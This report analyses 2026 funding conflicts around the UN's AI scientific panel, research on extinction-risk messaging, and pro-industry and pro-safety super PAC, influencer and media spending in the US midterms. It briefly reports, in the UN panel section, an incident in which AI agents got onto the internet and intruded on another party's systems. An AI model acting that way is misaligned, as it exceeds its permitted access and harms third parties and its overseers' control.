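The same dispute reached the United Nations in 2026. The General Assembly had set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the technology's opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate change. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, and the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Some members work for AI companies, including one at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft, according to AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026).

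The panel published its preliminary report in July. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. They also asked why the panel put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, an emphasis that matched the research interests of some prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, and said the missing details were not evidence of capture, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its subjects.

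In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, published by the British news outlet Byline Times on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. One such tie is LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to develop safer AI, which started in 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, among others.

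The UN requires panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. It also says that its staff do not direct the panel's work or approve its findings. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that officials assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed remedies where necessary, including recusal (stepping aside from a decision). He cites this as good practice. An official who admits that conflicts exist may therefore be describing a system that found and dealt with them.

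The interest declarations of the UN AI panel's members are not public, so outsiders cannot check them. Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the resolution creating the panel, unlike the arrangements for the IPCC, left its rules of procedure unsettled.

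A tie to a funder of OpenAI is also a much looser link to the company than a direct tie. Open Philanthropy has funded so much AI safety research that a panel without any of its grantees would lack many of the field's specialists. Bengio's own funding comes from a mix of sources. Kahl reports that a British government research programme, which also draws on industry and philanthropic money, awarded LawZero up to £697,756 while Bengio sat on the programme's advisory board. The government replied that the board has no role in choosing grants, but it did not answer a question in the House of Lords about which interests board members had declared.

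The panel's first thematic brief, dated 21 September, revived the argument over its priorities. It examined an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents got onto the internet and intruded on another party's systems. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated the incident mainly as a case of a model pursuing the wrong goals and gave too little attention to the company's failure of oversight. In Entman's terms, the panel framed the cause, and therefore the remedy, as technical.

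That framing could help OpenAI by drawing attention away from its legal liability, but it could equally help the company's critics, because a story about uncontrollable agents is an argument for stopping work on them. Evidence of funding ties is not enough to tell whose interests the framing serves, and the panel may have chosen it because its members believed it.

The critics disclosed interests of their own. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and her laboratory receives money from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's funders.

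### What the donors own

Donors who warn about AI have also put money into the companies that build it. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy's head at the time joined OpenAI's board. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that Tallinn had led its first funding round, worth $124 million, and that Moskovitz had taken part. Unlike the OpenAI grant, these investments bought shares. Moskovitz has said that he later moved his stake into a non-profit vehicle, which removes most of his personal gain but still leaves more money for his causes if Anthropic does well.

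Critics see two ways in which the warnings could raise the value of such a stake. One is regulatory capture, which David Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing. The other is publicity. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, regards warnings of extinction as free advertising for the industry.

Much of what the donors fund works against their financial interests. The six-month pause in the Future of Life Institute's letter would have applied to Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI and would have to obey stricter rules. Open Philanthropy financed OpenAI early on and now provides most of the funding for a centre whose reporters investigate the company. If a donor's only aim were to increase the value of AI shares, there would be better ways to spend $23 million than on accountability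 journalism.

The safest conclusion is that these donors have mixed interests and that their shares in Anthropic give them a particular reason to prefer rules that Anthropic can accept. If Tarbell fellows treated Anthropic more gently than OpenAI, and other reporters in the same newsrooms did not, that would be evidence that the shares affected coverage. Tani says fellows have criticised both companies, which is some evidence against such a bias, but he did not count the articles.

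### Whether warnings of extinction distract people

The most common objection to this funding is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the objection into two steps, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that hype then distracts from present harm. The paper finds the first step doubtful, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, which may in turn have caused the worry about extinction. Hype also doesn't necessarily distract from present harm.

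Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a more direct version of the objection. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They showed participants news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different dangers.

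The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms, as they should have if the objection were right. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

The large sample and random assignment make this good evidence of how such headlines affect individual readers. The researchers also had no obvious wish to defend the donors. Hoes wrote in a post summarising the result that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom", and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes the post with some irritation at the phrase. In a University of Zurich press release, she drew the careful conclusion that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

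The experiments did not cover institutions where attention is scarce, such as newspapers with a limited number of reporters and parliaments with a limited number of sitting days. Individual readers, by contrast, can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against a simple theory of distraction. It leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' priorities or the choice of experts. The UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk is an example of what the experiments could not test.

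Money is limited, but donors have separate budgets. Open Philanthropy also funds global health, so money it withheld from research on extinction risk from AI might have gone to malaria nets rather than a study of biased algorithms. Talk of extinction would take money from work on AI's present harms only where the same funder would otherwise have paid for that work, as a government research council might.

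Some campaigners doubt that the message works. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation, argue that communication centred on extinction "has not produced sustained mobilization", despite the money and attention behind it. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their tendency to underestimate exponential growth, and the difficulty of connecting extinction with their own lives. In their tests, messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more readily. The researchers design such campaigns and have a reason to recommend new ones, but the result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that readers already worried most about immediate harms. Donors who took the advice would spend money on problems that critics accuse them of neglecting.

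## Paid persuasion by the AI industry in the United States, 2025–2026

The AI industry, like the foundations that warn about AI, pays to influence the American debate. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, investors and executives in the industry paid for campaign advertising and posts by social media influencers, and OpenAI bought a talk show. A rival network with ties to Anthropic paid for advertising on the other side.

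Most of the campaign money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. A few years earlier, the industry had played little part in campaign finance.

### Two networks built alike

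Leading the Future launched in August 2025. According to Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter on technology money in politics, the group copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and shares a strategist with it. Fairshake built a very large fund, then used it to punish candidates who favoured strict regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. Public First appeared some months later to oppose Leading the Future and adopted a similar structure.

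| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Other super PAC | Building the Future | Public First PAC |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
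| Total the organisers say they have raised | Over $140 million (April 2026) | Over $80 million (June 2026) |

Wealthy supporters give to Leading the Future, which buys few advertisements itself. Most of what it pays out goes to two committees that buy them, Think Big and American Mission. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to each committee.

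The split lets the same donors appeal to opposite audiences. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative site Bellingcat. In Utah, Think Big promoted a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas American Mission promoted a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two partisan arms did much the same in Texas. None of these advertisements mentioned AI. Viewers could see which committee had paid, but would have had to look up its filings to learn about its donors.

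Sometimes voters could not have learned from the filings who funded a committee until after the election. Building the Future spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists no money raised by the committee up to 30 September, and post-election reports were not due until a month after the vote.

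Build American AI discloses even less. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described it at its launch as a "dark money" group, which can spend on politics without naming its donors. It planned to promote the industry's legislative agenda instead of candidates, and to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026.

### The $125 million

Koltai, citing Federal Election Commission filings, writes that Leading the Future's network received $125 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other counts of the same filings are much lower. Sataua lists $25 million from each founder and $25 million from the Brockmans, a total of $75 million. Citation Needed also counted about $75 million on record by the summer.

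The committee's bank balance fits the lower figure. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the FEC that it began the year with $39.3 million, took in $25.2 million by the end of March and paid out $13.4 million, leaving $51.1 million. In the next quarter it gave $10 million to each partisan arm and had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Those two gifts alone would have left $31.1 million, so the committee can have raised little new money that quarter unless it had other large expenses. If it had taken in $125 million and paid out $52 million, it would have had $73 million left by the autumn, but the whole network reported about $34 million.

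The larger totals come from the organisers. They claimed $125 million, and Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) later reported their figure of more than $140 million for Leading the Future and its affiliated groups. These totals could be larger because they include pledges, or gifts to Build American AI that never appear in FEC filings. The organisers also had a reason to publicise the largest number they could defend, because a politician who expects $140 million of hostile advertising may back down before anyone spends it.

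The filings also leave some spending unclear. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, states that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

### Anthropic's gift and its condition

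On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action. It wrote that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards, and mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money. Bloomberg Government presented the gift as support for candidates in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

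Many articles wrongly assumed that Anthropic's donation to Public First Action could be used to influence federal elections. Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, asked Anthropic whether the donation complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the mistaken articles, which included Transformer's own. The mistake probably helped Public First by making it look like a better match for its rival than it was.

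Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. This time it stated the condition publicly and in broader terms, saying that neither donation could be used to help or defeat a candidate at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026).

Public First Action could have kept to that condition. According to Koltai's figures, it gave its three super PACs $24.3 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that $20 million of the group's total had come from Anthropic, which left about $60 million from other donors, more than enough to cover the transfers. Outsiders cannot confirm whose donations funded the transfers, because the group does not have to name its donors.

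The condition does not completely separate Anthropic's money from the elections. US tax rules bar a group of this kind from making campaigning its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must stay below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Public education can also come close to campaigning. In one advertisement, the group told viewers that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him in support of AI safeguards.

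Other Anthropic money went directly to elections. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, and employees can each give up to $5,000 a year to a committee that the company set up in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Brockmans' $25 million was also personal. Leading the Future's donors on record are OpenAI's president and investors, not the company itself, though critics often call it "OpenAI's super PAC".

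### Influencers and unlabelled sponsors

In May 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that spread Build American AI's messages. An agency called SM4 had invited Lorenz to take part, and several other creators described similar approaches. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against Big Tech, reprints long passages of the article in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

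An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted creators to explain "why beating China is so important". In a sample script, the speaker has just learned that China might overtake the United States in AI, collect data about her and her children, and take American jobs. The script ends, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" In Entman's terms, it frames a foreign rival as the problem and faster American development as the obvious remedy, and it leaves out regulation.

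The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. Creators first praised American AI in ordinary posts about family routines and personal productivity, and later posts were to mention China directly. Build American AI started with left-leaning women who post about lifestyle and family. According to a briefing document, it then wanted left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. Their audiences might distrust the same message from an industry lobbyist or a Republican politician. Some creators refused because they did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages.

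Two mothers who took part, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor. Their followers could tell that somebody had paid for the posts, but not that the payment came from a group with a stake in AI law.

The Tech Oversight Project calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded", and its release includes no reply from any of the three. The claim about OpenAI and Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, goes beyond the public record. *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026) describes Leading the Future's backers as co-founders of the two companies, which does not show that the companies themselves gave money. Build American AI does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot confirm or rule out a company payment.

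The same release also left out a caveat about a news site. In April, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an email to an advocacy group from a "Michael Chen", apparently a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. Searches turned up no such reporter. Model Republic found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for Leading the Future, and wrote that the super PAC "appears to be" paying for it. Ten days later, the Tech Oversight Project stated as fact that Leading the Future was behind the site. University press officers left out caveats in the same way in the Cardiff studies.

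A larger set of paid posts became public after the election. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been taking money for over a year to promote articles about AI. The evidence was shortened links that passed through a tracking address linked to Urban Legend, an agency that pays creators for clicks. Of at least two dozen AI campaigns, only three promoted an article urging caution. Most posts had no label, though one was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

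The links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns but not of who ordered them, and Urban Legend declined to comment. One of the most common themes was that OpenAI and Anthropic were "woke", so at least some of the clients probably did not support OpenAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies, publishes Model Republic. Donors who warn about AI also use influencers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety.

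### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought TBPN, a live technology and business programme that runs for three hours every weekday (OpenAI, 2026). Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, had interviewed the heads of Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions* (Shontell, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that put the price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even $100 million would be more than all the AI super PACs spent on the midterms, and 20 times the roughly $5 million the show earned in 2025.

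OpenAI promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. But the show reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who also oversaw the company's chief economist. Fidji Simo, the executive who announced the purchase, wanted to use the team's marketing talent "outside of the show", so the people who decide how to cover OpenAI are also supposed to help promote it.

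TBPN was to close its advertising business, according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*. That removes other sponsors' influence but leaves the show with one source of income. Coogan told viewers that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show is live. Altman wrote that he didn't expect them "to go any easier on us". He had invested in Coogan's first company and had known Coogan for about 13 years, so the show was not entirely independent of Altman even before the sale.

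Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the show's coverage before and after April. The broadcasts are public, so a researcher could easily count how often executives from Google, Anthropic and other rivals appear, and compare how the hosts handle bad news about OpenAI and about its competitors. Axios doubted at the time that rivals would keep appearing. Until someone makes the comparison, the public has to rely on assurances from OpenAI and the hosts that the show is independent.

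### Where the election money went

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law.

Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. These figures add up to more than Sledge's total, perhaps because the two reporters counted different committees or dates. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future's advertising worked, because AI groups spent almost twice as much for Bores as against him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not remove the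 issue.

The networks then pulled back. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The networks may also have held back because money can go further in primaries, where fewer people vote, and Leading the Future says that it is planning for 2028 as well. The group finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

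By 6 November, groups that favour stricter rules had spent $44.4 million on the elections and the industry's side $27.9 million, according to Transformer's tracker, cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Leading the Future's critics had expected to be outspent, and in the spring Transformer had described Public First as possibly "a paper tiger". Some of the $44.4 million came from newer groups that oppose the industry's political power and whose donors include teachers' unions and technology workers. The combined $72.3 million is less than the $79 million in White's tracker because the two trackers cover different committees or dates.

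### Who won

The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. Candidates backed by Leading the Future also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina.

Gage, who runs the policy institute Higher Ground, names 13 general election candidates in her account of the two networks' results, not counting the easy wins in safe seats. Sorted by party, the candidates show a clear pattern.

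| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so a candidate's party explains these results better than the source of the money. In Florida's 25th district the networks backed opposite sides. The industry's network, Leading the Future, spent about $260,000 through its Democratic arm on Jared Moskowitz, who won. The safety network, Public First, spent about $857,000 through its Republican arm on his opponent.

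All 11 targets of two of the newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost. Both groups targeted the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A Democratic wave does not explain his defeat, but many things other than the groups' opposition could.

### What the polls show

Americans were wary of AI before most of this money was spent. When Anthropic made its first gift in February, it cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. A CNN poll in September found that more than 75% had fears or concerns about AI's growth (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The polls' questions differ too much to show whether opinion changed.

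Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn't Create America's Data-Center Revolt* (2026) reports a survey that asked the same question twice. The share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in March to 61% in June and July, while the industry was paying for advertisements and influencers. On election day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states.

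In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The figure does not show which way the issue moved them, because a voter who wanted construction jobs from a data centre could have given the same answer as one who feared a higher electricity bill.

Novaknown also reports that OpenAI banned accounts, probably run by a Chinese operation, that posed as Americans complaining about data centres and power prices. OpenAI found no sign that the posts had reached many people outside the operation's own network or changed opinion. This finding is fairly credible, because it would have suited the company to blame foreign accounts for the opposition.

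### Opinion, access or backlash

Little evidence suggests that the industry's money improved Americans' opinion of AI. In the one repeated survey, opinion moved against the industry. The campaign advertisements were meant to elect particular people, and so many of them did not mention AI that they could hardly have changed minds about it. Build American AI and its influencers did try to change opinion, but no published study measures whether their posts changed viewers' minds. Opposition to data centres might have risen even faster without the posts. A randomised experiment on them, like Hoes and Gilardi's on headlines, could test the effect on individuals.

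One argument that the money bought access to politicians is that Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, where it could not affect the result but could earn a future lawmaker's gratitude. Backing winners also makes the network look powerful. In a story reprinted on a congressman's website, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and two had primaries still to come, though much of that record may come from choosing favourites.

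Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed after the midterms to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates. White argues that such groups influence Congress mainly because lawmakers fear them, and that the defeats have weakened that fear.

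The new Congress's vote on a national AI law will make it clearer whether AI money influenced the winners. A vote the industry likes will be weak evidence by itself, because the networks picked people who already agreed with them, just as companies may pick professors who already agree with them. Better evidence would be a lawmaker who changed position after receiving help, or who softened a bill after seeing what happened to Bores.

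The third possibility is that the spending provoked a backlash. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...". Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of Bores's primary, and its organisers attributed this to anger at the pro-industry super PACs. In October, Altman, whose company's president was among the largest donors, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

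In a survey that Landymore reports, three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. The answers may not predict how people would vote. The question describes something illegal, since super PACs may not donate to candidates. Guardrails Action, which asked the question, is allied with a super PAC that campaigns against AI money. People who disapprove when a pollster raises the subject may never learn about the spending in their own district, or may care more about the candidate's party.

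Andrews made sure that South Carolina voters did learn about it, and her victory is the best single example for the backlash theory, but Republicans lost almost everywhere that year. The ballot measures are stronger evidence of hostility because voters decided on data centres directly, without a party label beside the question. However, they voted against the buildings, and many would probably have done so even if Leading the Future had spent nothing.
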